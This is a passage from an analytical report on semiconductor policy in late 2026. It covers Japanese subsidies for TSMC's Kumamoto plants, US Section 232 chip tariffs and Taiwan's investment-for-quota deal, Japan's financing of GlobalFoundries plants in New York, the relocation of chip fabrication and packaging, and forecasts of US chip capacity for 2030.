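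Joint funding goes mostly to research. In 2023, 14 EU countries agreed to put up to €8.1 billion into a shared set of chip projects, including the projects' first industrial use. Japan's financing of two GlobalFoundries plants in the United States is a rare case of one ally paying for factories in another. Pax Silica's $250 million fund is too small to affect where a leading factory goes.

### If Japan stopped paying in Kumamoto

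The second Kumamoto plant depends on more government aid. The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory* (2026) reports that TSMC has said it will build in phases according to demand and "on the premise of government support". METI has approved only the first phase, of 6,000 wafers a month, and has asked for more money in the 2027 budget. Taiwan's economy ministry has already authorized 15,000 wafers a month, according to Focus Taiwan.

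Jawa Pos says the investment could rise from $10.8 billion to more than $15.7 billion with enough aid. If that paid for all 15,000 wafers a month, the first 6,000 would cost about $1.8 million per wafer of monthly capacity and the other 9,000 only about $540,000, because the building would already be there. If Japan paid the same 38 percent of the increase, it would owe roughly another 290 billion yen, for a total of about 940 billion, well above the 732 billion it first offered.

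If parliament refused, the plant would probably still open, since TSMC is due to receive the first grant and has promised ten years of production. But it would be small, with high costs per wafer, and Japan would have paid for the most expensive part and got less than half of the planned output. When newer nodes arrive, TSMC would have little reason to upgrade a plant of that size without another grant.

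Tokyo has some bargaining power. Extra capacity is cheap for TSMC once the building exists, so the company might add it for a subsidy of much less than 38 percent while AI chips are scarce. But TSMC could answer that the same machines would earn a 35 percent tax credit in Arizona.

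## Tariff relief in exchange for factories

Grants and tax credits cost the American government money for every plant they support. The government can also bargain with tariffs, by offering to exempt chipmakers that build in the United States. Since January 2026 Taiwan has promised hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, partly to secure such an exemption. By early December the Trump administration still had not imposed the tariff that would make the exemption valuable.

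### The narrow tariff and the wider one

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department has 270 days to investigate and report, and the president then has 90 days to decide. The president does not need Congress's approval, and the law sets no maximum tariff rate. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers, but the ruling did not affect Section 232.

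According to the president's proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10 percent of those it needs. The proclamation sets out a plan in two phases.

The first phase is a 25 percent tariff on a few AI chips. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies, or most consumer and industrial uses. It therefore covers mainly chips that are imported and then re-exported, and White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the covered imports as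 not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation does not allow this. In practice, the tariff is a charge on H200s bound for China, and it gives American data-centre operators no reason to prefer chips made in Arizona.

The data-centre exemption could end. The commerce secretary had to update the president on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported in late August that the department had not published its review. Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year, eliminate 243,000 jobs, and lead companies to cancel, delay or build elsewhere about $450 billion of planned capacity. These figures are probably too high, because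 the association's members include large data-centre operators, who would pay the tariff.

The second phase is a broader tariff on chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips, at a rate described in the proclamation only as "significant". Companies that invest in American production would pay less. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy in September (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026) and described it as "if you build here, you don't pay" (Taipei Times, *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments*, 2026). The broader tariff was still unannounced on 26 November (Reuters in The Straits Times, *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*) and had not appeared by the first days of December.

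The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that in late November the US Trade Representative's office proposed a separate set of tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of building too much factory capacity. According to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, the proposal exempts chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment, except that Chinese technology would be charged up to 10 percent more. The office must decide by 11 March 2027.

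### What Taiwan promised and what it received

On 15 January 2026 the offices that serve as unofficial embassies for the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, Taiwanese companies will make at least $250 billion of new investments in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees.

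Taiwan describes the second sum differently. According to 陳 in *台美關稅談判承諾建立「雙向投資機制」 美擴大對台投資5大產業*, the government says it will not invest this money itself but will guarantee part of the loans that banks make to Taiwanese companies, up to $250 billion in total lending. BowerGroupAsia warned in *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* that Washington's "at least" turns Taiwan's maximum into a minimum.

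Taiwan would need to hold far less than $250 billion in reserve to back the guarantees. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said the government planned to cover 50 to 60 percent of each loan and to set aside one dollar for every 15 to 20 dollars guaranteed, according to Taiwan Today. On those terms, $250 billion in loans would require reserves of $6.25 billion to $10 billion. The programme has begun with $800 million that companies can apply to use, and ministers told parliament on 4 December that they would not rush into a second stage, according to udn's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*.

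In return, the United States agreed to cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent, down from 20, and its Section 232 tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and timber at the same rate. The Commerce Department also promised duty-free quotas for chips and a "lower preferential" rate above them, which its summary does not specify. Cheng says that rate is at most 15 percent, with no ordinary duty on top, and would fall if the United States set a lower one (udn's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*). A Federal Register notice in May put the terms for other goods into effect but did not mention chips (Taipei Times, 2026). Taiwan's 15 percent ceiling for chips therefore still depends on an American order that has not been published.

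### A quota for 100,000 wafers

A Taiwanese company that is building an American plant may import 2.5 times its planned capacity without paying Section 232 duty during the approved construction period. Once the plant is complete, the company may import 1.5 times the new capacity without paying that duty.

Suppose a company plans a plant for 100,000 wafers a year and sells 400,000 wafers' worth of chips a year in the United States. Each wafer is worth $20,000, the quota applies yearly, and the tariff on imports outside the quota is 15 percent.

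| | No American plant | Plant under construction | Plant complete and full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers made in the United States | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Duty-free imports | 0 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Imports that pay duty | 400,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Yearly duty | $1.2 billion | $450 million | $450 million |

When the plant opens, the quota falls by 100,000 wafers, which equals the plant's capacity. The company therefore saves $750 million a year both before and after completion. Those savings would take eight years to cover the extra $6 billion building cost in the earlier Arizona example, although the tax credit already covers most of it.

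A new plant does not start at full output, though. If it made only 50,000 wafers in its first year, the company would have to import 350,000 and pay $600 million in duty on 200,000 of them. Companies will therefore want officials to approve a long construction period, and a company that expects to struggle with a new process has a reason to finish its plant late.

The calculation simplifies how chips are traded. Most of TSMC's wafers become packaged chips in Asia, and many enter the United States inside servers or phones. The published terms do not specify how customs officers would convert a rack of servers into wafers, or whether the chip designer or the foundry would use up the quota. A duty-free quota also saves a company nothing until a tariff exists. Cheng said in May that Taiwan's government would help each company negotiate its own quota and hoped any chip tariff would come afterwards,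 according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026).

### TSMC's pledges and its spending

TSMC first planned to spend $65 billion on three plants in Arizona. In March 2025 it added $100 billion, for a total of $165 billion, and in July 2026 it added another $100 billion for four more facilities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the July increase to the January deal with Taiwan, while TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, cites strong demand from American customers in the same release.

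At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, President Trump put TSMC's total investment there at $365 billion. Republic World's *Trump Touts Tariff Success As TSMC Pumps Another $100 Billion* and Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion* reported this as a new pledge by Wei. But The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* reported that a TSMC spokesperson said the figure was still $265 billion. The spokesperson is almost certainly right, since the articles that give $365 billion still list 12 plants, the same number as in July.

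TSMC's $265 billion American plan has no public deadline. The company invested $40.9 billion worldwide in 2025. At that rate, the plan would take about six and a half years if TSMC spent its entire budget on it, or about 13 years if half the budget went to Arizona. TSMC is likely to raise its budget while AI demand lasts and to cut its plans if demand falls.

It is also unclear which pledges count towards Taiwan's $250 billion. Other Taiwanese companies plan to invest $20 billion on top of an earlier $35 billion, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026). Including TSMC's July pledge, the total since the memorandum is $155 billion. If TSMC's older $165 billion also counts, the total is $320 billion, which is already above the target. The Commerce Department's use of "new" suggests the smaller total, but Taiwanese officials left the question open when the memorandum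 was signed.

### Japan's money in New York

Japan made its own deal in 2025, promising to put $550 billion into the United States in return for lower tariffs. In October 2026 the two governments chose GlobalFoundries for part of that money. Japan will finance up to $21 billion for two plants in Malta, New York, and GlobalFoundries will supply the technology and run the plants, according to ExecutiveGov. Each plant would cost about $10 billion and could process about 900,000 wafers a year. The first should open in 2029.

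That is around $130,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, compared with about $1.8 million in the first phase of TSMC's 3-nanometre plant in Kumamoto. GlobalFoundries does not make chips below 12 nanometres, so these plants will supply many ordinary chips but probably no AI processors.

The US president selects projects from a committee's recommendations, and the investments run until 19 January 2029, according to the memorandum published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. Japan provides the money mainly through its state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation and through commercial banks whose loans a state insurer covers. Japan may decline a project, but the United States may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

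Japan also carries most of the risk. Under the memorandum, the two countries share a project's cash equally until Japan has received a set amount, roughly its investment plus interest. After that, the United States takes 90 percent. If Japan put $10 billion into the first plant, the plant would have to generate about $20 billion of spare cash before Japan recovered even its principal. If the plant failed, Japan's state lender and insurer would take most of the loss. GlobalFoundries would lose future income, and perhaps some money if its contract makes it responsible for cost overruns.

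Japan's commitment in Malta, New York, is larger than the $14 billion it has set aside for seven factory plans at home. The comparison somewhat overstates Japan's generosity to the Americans, because it expects repayment of the New York money but not of the domestic money.

### What the threat has achieved

The method works quickly. TSMC added $100 billion six months after the memorandum, a much shorter wait than for the first CHIPS Act awards. It also costs the government little, since a duty-free quota means giving up only revenue from a tariff that does not yet exist. But TSMC can claim the 35 percent tax credit on plants it starts in time, so the government is offering tariff relief as well as subsidies.

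A quota should also last longer than a grant, because it continues after the plant opens and grows if the company adds capacity. That gives TSMC some reason to keep expanding in Arizona after it has spent its award. Some in the industry like the predictability. The chairman of the Taiwanese chip-analysis company MSScorps described the deal as more American production in exchange for steadier market access and policy, according to HK01's *美台關稅15%｜半導體業者評價：以更高赴美比重換取政策確定性*.

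Enforcement is much weaker than under the CHIPS Act, which pays companies only as they reach milestones. The memorandum has no timetable, and Cheng said companies would decide for themselves when to invest. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has dropped its two planned New York plants after struggling to get the export approval it wanted for Dalian.

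The tariffs proposed in November could rise from 15 to 25 percent for Taiwan and South Korea, and to 20 percent for Japan, if American officials find their commitments unsatisfactory. The increase may fall on companies that did not cause the shortfall. Chips are exempt, so if TSMC built factories too slowly, a Taiwanese maker of machine tools would face the higher tariff.

### Higher prices and worried allies

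A broad chip tariff would raise prices long before it produced many American chips. At 25 percent, it would add about $8,000 to a B200 processor imported at its price of about $32,000. Until new American plants opened, buyers would have few untaxed chips to switch to. Quotas would reduce the price increase for TSMC's customers, at least for chips made by companies with large plans for American factories.

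Memory would be harder to replace. Lee puts Korean companies' share of the DRAM market at more than 70 percent, and SK hynix does not expect to mass-produce its next generation of HBM in Indiana until the second half of 2029. While memory is scarce, Samsung and SK hynix could probably pass most of a tariff on to American customers, which makes the tariff threat against them less convincing.

The United States is also pressing South Korea over the chip plants it supports at home. American trade officials say this support could create a glut, and they criticise the country's tax incentives and infrastructure spending, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion*. A glut is possible, since the memory market has had several. But South Korea's 20 percent tax credit for large companies is smaller than the American one, so Seoul can fairly ask why only its support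 is considered unreasonable.

In Taiwan, critics fear that the deal will hollow out the chip industry and weaken the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips deters a Chinese attack. Lutnick wants 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States. Cheng has called that impossible, and Taiwan's economy ministry expects about 80 percent of 5-nanometre and newer chips to come from Taiwan in 2036, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). Cheng calls the American plants an extension of the industry, which is fair while output in Taiwan is still growing.

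The published quota formula gives Taiwan some protection because it counts capacity and does not mention the process node. A 4-nanometre plant in Arizona would earn the same quota per wafer as a 2-nanometre one, so TSMC could qualify for tariff relief while Taiwan's export limits kept the company's newest process on the island.

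## Where design, fabrication and assembly have moved

As of December 2026, chip design has hardly moved. Advanced fabrication has started in the United States, but Taiwan still does most of it, and TSMC's advanced packaging remains in Taiwan. Announcements are a poor guide to where chips come from, because much of the capacity that governments have paid or bargained for is not yet operating. TSMC, for example, plans twelve plants in Arizona, and one of them is making chips.

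### Design

Most of the leading processor designers still have their headquarters in California. Screening, tariffs and factory subsidies gave them little reason to move, since they own no factories. Their engineers are more widely spread. Indian officials estimate that a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, mostly for foreign companies. Malaysia is trying to build a design industry, and agreed in 2025 to pay Arm, the British designer of processor cores, $250 million over ten years for designs and training.

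The controls have changed much more for Chinese designers, who are still in China but have lost most of their choice of foundry. Some made their chips slower. Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI processors, cut the speed of its main chip in 2022 so that TSMC could keep making it, but the United States put Biren on the Entity List a year later. Others stayed under BIS's limit of 30 billion transistors. Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, which TSMC made at 3 nanometres, has 19 billion. BIS closed that route to Chinese designers last month, so a successor to Xiaomi's chip would need a licence.

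Most of the rest depend on SMIC. When TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone in December 2025, it found a processor made with a new SMIC process, denser than the old 7-nanometre one but much less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre chips. Hindustan Times quotes David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein, who thinks Chinese chipmakers are "not able to shrink any more" with the machines they have. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. One of its AI systems links 384 processors, while NVIDIA's comparable rack has 72. The system works, but it uses far more wafers and electricity, and SMIC's wafer output is limited.

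### Fabrication

The table lists the main new plants outside Taiwan, South Korea and China, with the date each company first gave for production.

| Plant | Process | First planned | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm | 2024 | Volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | 2026 | Installing machines; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
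| TSMC Arizona, third | 2 nm and newer | End of the decade | Under construction; machines due from September 2027 |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A (2 nm class) | 2024 | Volume production since 2025 |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 62 | Newest Intel processes | 2024 | Installing machines; due by the end of 2028 |
| Intel Ohio, first | Newest Intel processes | 2025 | Building due in 2030, chips in 2030 or 2031 |
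| Intel Ohio, second | Newest Intel processes | After the first | Building due in 2031, chips in 2032 |
| Samsung Texas, first | 2 nm | 2024 | Trial production due this month, volume in 2027 |
| Samsung Texas, second | 2 nm | 2030 | Construction due to start in November 2026 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first | 22–28 nm | 2024 | Volume production since December 2024 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second | 3 nm | 2027 | Due in December 2028 |
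| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | 2027 | Some chips due by March 2028, others at least a year later |
| TSMC Dresden | 12–28 nm | 2027 | Structure finished; production due by the end of 2027 |

Three of these 13 plants make chips in volume, and only the two in Arizona make advanced ones.

TSMC's first Arizona plant shows that advanced fabrication can move without losing quality. Herald Business' *'No scraps left for rivals'* reports that the plant's yield, the share of chips that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's main plants in Taiwan. Apple says the plant is making more than 100 million chips for its products this year, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), which notes that one phone or tablet can contain several.

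TSMC's newer processes are taking much longer to reach Arizona from Taiwan than its first one did. TSMC (2022) had promised 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2026. The company later delayed it to 2028 and has since brought it forward, most recently to the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its October earnings call. Volume production in Taiwan began at the end of 2022, so Arizona will start nearly five years later, compared with a little over two years for 4-nanometre chips.

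The third plant may do better. TSMC will have taken three or four quarters to get from the first machines to volume production at the second plant. The third is due to receive machines in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). At the same pace, it would start production in the second half of 2028, about three years after Taiwan and well within TSMC's public target. Taiwan's export limits could still delay it, but Tom's Hardware expects TSMC to be making the next generation in Taiwan by late 2028 (*TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*), which would allow it to export the older one under a one-generation rule.

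Intel is the only company making 2-nanometre-class chips in volume in the United States, and it makes them mostly for itself. Its foundry business had revenue of $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, most of it from other parts of Intel, and an operating loss of about $2.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel’s $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*. Intel had spent more than $5 billion of a planned $28 billion on its Ohio site by the end of 2025.

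Samsung began building in Taylor, Texas, in 2022 and is about two years behind schedule. 世界新聞網's *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產* reports that trial production could start in the second half of December, though Samsung has not confirmed a date. Some reports say the plant will be "operating" from the end of the year, meaning that Samsung will be testing the machines and the process. Commercial production should follow in 2027, with Tesla's AI6 processor in the second half of that year. Samsung's second plant there will be about one and a half times the size of the first, according to 서's *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공*.

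In Europe, TSMC's Dresden plant is on schedule and within budget (Focus Taiwan, *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track*, 2026), but its machines will arrive only in the second half of 2027 (dpa-AFX, *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik*, 2026). Judging by TSMC's experience in Arizona, production "by the end of 2027" probably means first wafers, with useful volumes in 2028. Europe's most advanced working line is Intel's in Ireland, which started using EUV in 2023. Intel began building it years before the European Chips Act.

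Taiwan still dominates production of the newest chips. TSMC makes all its 2-nanometre chips there, and those chips brought in 8 percent of its wafer revenue, or more than $3 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Over the next few years, the company plans to add 13 plants in Taiwan, which already has about nine-tenths of TSMC's capacity, and five or six abroad, counting packaging plants. Two of the new Taiwanese plants will make 3-nanometre chips, compared with one new plant in Arizona, and are due in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028.

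Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, argues that TSMC is using foreign sites to meet demand that Taiwan cannot, rather than moving plants out of Taiwan. The construction plans support his argument. An analyst cited by the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao worries that foreign customers would depend on Taiwan much less if 30 or 40 percent of capacity were eventually abroad.

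### Assembly

AI chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported this for NVIDIA's Blackwell processors in early July, and *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported the same for a newer Blackwell model three weeks later. The chips go there because TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Taiwan, according to La Tercera's *Por qué los chips para IA fabricados en EE.UU. deben viajar*, which draws on CNBC reporting. A war or blockade around Taiwan would therefore stop the supply of finished AI processors from Arizona almost as quickly as from Taiwan.

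TSMC began early work on its first American packaging plant this year. It has also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Amkor is building a $7 billion site there and expects to start production in early 2028. According to Business News This Week's *The Missing Link in America's Semiconductor Revival Is Advanced Chip Packaging*, American packaging plants can take over from Taiwan in 2028 or 2029. The article also reports that the Trump administration refused to fund a packaging research centre in Arizona for which its predecessor had planned $1.1 billion.

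An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, and SK hynix does not expect to supply its next generation from Indiana until late 2029. An American-made processor packaged in Arizona with Korean memory is possible from about 2028, but SK hynix's part of the work will not also be done in the United States until about 2030.

Intel, which already does advanced packaging in New Mexico and Oregon, offers a possible shortcut. It is seeking outside customers, and Amazon and Cisco are among the companies using or considering the service. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed the alternative in July, telling analysts that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (TSMC). A designer could have TSMC make its dies in Phoenix and Intel package them in New Mexico. But it would have to adapt the chip to Intel's method, which differs from TSMC's, so this suits a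 new design much better than one already in production.

Ordinary packaging has spread further, mainly within Asia. Malaysia puts its share of world assembly, test and packaging at about 13 percent, and Intel has almost finished an advanced packaging complex in Penang. In Vietnam, Amkor opened a $1.6 billion plant near Hanoi in 2023. In a 2024 report, the Boston Consulting Group expected Vietnam's share of world assembly capacity to rise from 1 percent in 2022 to 8 or 9 percent in 2032. India's first three packaging plants are now in commercial production.

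Chip packaging can move out of China and remain under Chinese control. In 2016, China's Tongfu Microelectronics bought 85 percent stakes in AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang, Malaysia, so a processor that AMD sends to Penang instead of Suzhou may still pass through a Chinese-controlled plant.

### China's own capacity

China has added more fabrication capacity than any other country, nearly all of it for older chips. The industry association SEMI forecast that plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, would be able to process 10.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in 2025, almost a third of the world total.

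SMIC's low yields and the number of immersion DUV machines it can buy and maintain limit China's production of advanced chips. China is stronger in assembly, where JCET and Tongfu were the world's third- and fourth-largest contractors in 2024. If Chinese foundries could make enough good dies, Chinese companies could probably package most of them, though HBM would remain a problem.

### Which causes fit the dates

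TSMC announced its first Arizona plant on 15 May 2020, the same day the United States tightened its rules against Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. This was more than two years before the CHIPS Act became law and ChatGPT set off the AI boom, so AI demand cannot explain the choice. The most likely explanation is the one TSMC's founder gave, that the American government asked the company to build there, with subsidies in prospect and large American customers to supply.

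AI demand fits the later dates much better. TSMC, Samsung and Intel could all claim the same tax credit, and all three won large grants, but their progress followed their orders. TSMC sped up its second plant, while Samsung made slow progress on its plant until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025. Intel slowed its Ohio project the same year Congress raised the credit. In WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026), the mayor of New Albany said Intel had been open about needing customers to keep the project moving. Subsidies were clearly not enough to get a plant finished, but the comparison cannot show that they were unnecessary, because none of the three companies built without them.

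Packaging helps separate the effects of AI demand and government policy. AI customers have been as short of packaging as of anything else since 2023, and TSMC responded by expanding in Taiwan, where its packaging engineers and suppliers are. It committed to packaging plants in Arizona only in March 2025, after President Trump had threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips. AI demand alone therefore seems to add capacity where the industry already is. But by March 2025 TSMC also had a commercial reason to package chips in Arizona, because its first plant there had just begun producing wafers.

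The effect of tariffs is the hardest to determine. Importers of most chips have paid no chip tariff, and Taiwanese industry sources told udn in November that tariffs had made little difference to them. The threat of tariffs could still have encouraged investment. President Trump credited it at the Arizona ceremony on 4 December, while TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, attributed July's extra $100 billion to customer demand and a wish to keep business from rivals. "We have no intention of leaving food on the table for anyone else," he told Bloomberg and Reuters. Neither man is a neutral source. Wei said in July that the timetable for the money would depend mostly on the market, so the threat may have sped up the pledge more than the building of factories.

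Some customers want a second location. In a copy of an earlier call posted on the forum SemiWiki, TSMC said that customers "value some geographic flexibility" and that its overseas decisions also need a certain level of government support. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5 and 20 percent more than chips from Taiwan, and AMD buys them anyway. AMD's purchases are stronger evidence than TSMC's statement, but a company that expected a 25 percent chip tariff would also accept a 20 percent premium, so the purchases do not prove that AMD wants a safer supply.

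The causes are easier to identify for Dresden and the first Kumamoto plant. They make chips for cars, cameras and factory equipment, which neither the AI boom nor the American controls on advanced chips affected much. Companies planned both plants after the 2021 shortage had stopped car production lines. Customers bought stakes in both, Sony and the car-parts maker Denso in Kumamoto and three European chip companies in Dresden. The shortage created the demand for local supply, and the subsidies probably determined whether anyone would build the plants.

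#### What export controls did to supply chains

The best-known study of American export controls and supply chains is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva. It compares American suppliers of the Chinese companies under controls with other American companies, before and after the United States imposed the controls.

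The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that faced no controls. The economists found no evidence that suppliers replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain, a loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

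The study is good evidence that controls cut commercial ties further than the law requires, but weaker evidence about factories, because it tracks who sells to whom and was published before the Arizona plant opened. A toolmaker that loses a Chinese customer can replace it only when another chipmaker builds a plant, which takes years. By 2026 chipmakers outside China were buying far more equipment, mainly because of demand for AI.

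Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026) study the effect of the CHIPS Act on jobs, but not the effect of the export controls. Bernstein's estimates are more directly relevant to the controls. Local toolmakers' share of sales in China is growing, which suggests that some of the business American suppliers gave up stayed in China.

The clearest case of controls moving production is Huawei, whose chip production went from Taiwan to mainland China. Controls have also stopped the Korean-owned memory plants in Wuxi and Xi'an from expanding, but they did not require the owners to build in the United States instead, and the owners have built mostly in South Korea.

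The chip controls played little part in bringing packaging to Southeast Asia. Amkor chose Vietnam in 2021, a year before the main controls, when wages and American tariffs on Chinese goods already gave companies reasons to look beyond China. The Nexperia dispute is an exception, since it pushed packaging out of Dongguan within months.

Gains in one allied country may also come at another's expense. TSMC denied a 2025 report that it was delaying its second Japanese plant to speed up work in Arizona, according to ANI's *TSMC denies media reports on US expansion impacting global projects* (2025). The plant has since switched to a newer process and is now due to open about a year later than first planned, which is consistent with both the report and TSMC's denial.

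### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts of the American share differ partly because they measure different things.

| Forecaster | What it measures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, 2024 | US share of the world's leading-edge logic chips | About 20% by 2030 |
| Boston Consulting Group, 2024 | US share of logic capacity below 10 nm | 28% in 2032, from none in 2022 |
| Taiwan's economy ministry, 2026 | Split of capacity at 5 nm and below between Taiwan and the US | 85 to 15 in 2030, 80 to 20 in 2036 |
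| President Trump, 2026 | US share of world chip capacity | 50% by the end of his term |

The Taiwanese forecast looks the most realistic for TSMC. Suppose the company has 90 units of capacity in Taiwan and 10 abroad, and builds 30 percent of its new capacity abroad, roughly the split of its planned plants. Adding 50 units would raise the overseas share to 17 percent. Doubling total capacity would raise it to only 20 percent, and some of that would be in Japan, Germany and China. Intel and Samsung will add to the American total, so Raimondo's 20 percent is possible, but only if Samsung's first Texas plant works well and Intel fills both its Arizona plants.

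The recent pledges will add little chipmaking capacity by 2030. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and the second will take nearly five. At that pace, a plant begun this month would reach volume production between mid-2030 and late 2031. Huang told Reuters that the supply of construction workers and infrastructure physically limits the pace of building, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*. When the president's term ends in January 2029, at most five of the American plants in the first table will have been in volume production for long, too few to give the United States half the world's capacity.

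Past delays are a reason to discount the later dates. Of the ten plants in the first table that companies expected to open by 2027, only TSMC's first Arizona plant and its first Kumamoto plant opened in the planned year, and Dresden is still on schedule. Delays at the others range from about a year at Intel's Fab 52 to five or more in Ohio. TSMC has kept closest to its dates, and the worst delays are at Intel, which has struggled to find outside customers. Samsung's second Texas plant, due in 2030, also depends on orders.

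The European Union is on course to miss its 2030 chipmaking target by a wide margin. China set out in 2015 to make 40 percent of the chips it uses by 2020 and reached about 16 percent, according to the research firm IC Insights. China has done much better at expanding capacity. The research firm Yole forecast in 2025 that mainland China's share of the world's foundry capacity would rise from 21 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2030, which would put it ahead of Taiwan. Nearly all of that capacity would be for older chips, and a ban on new immersion DUV machines under the MATCH Act would make that share harder to reach.
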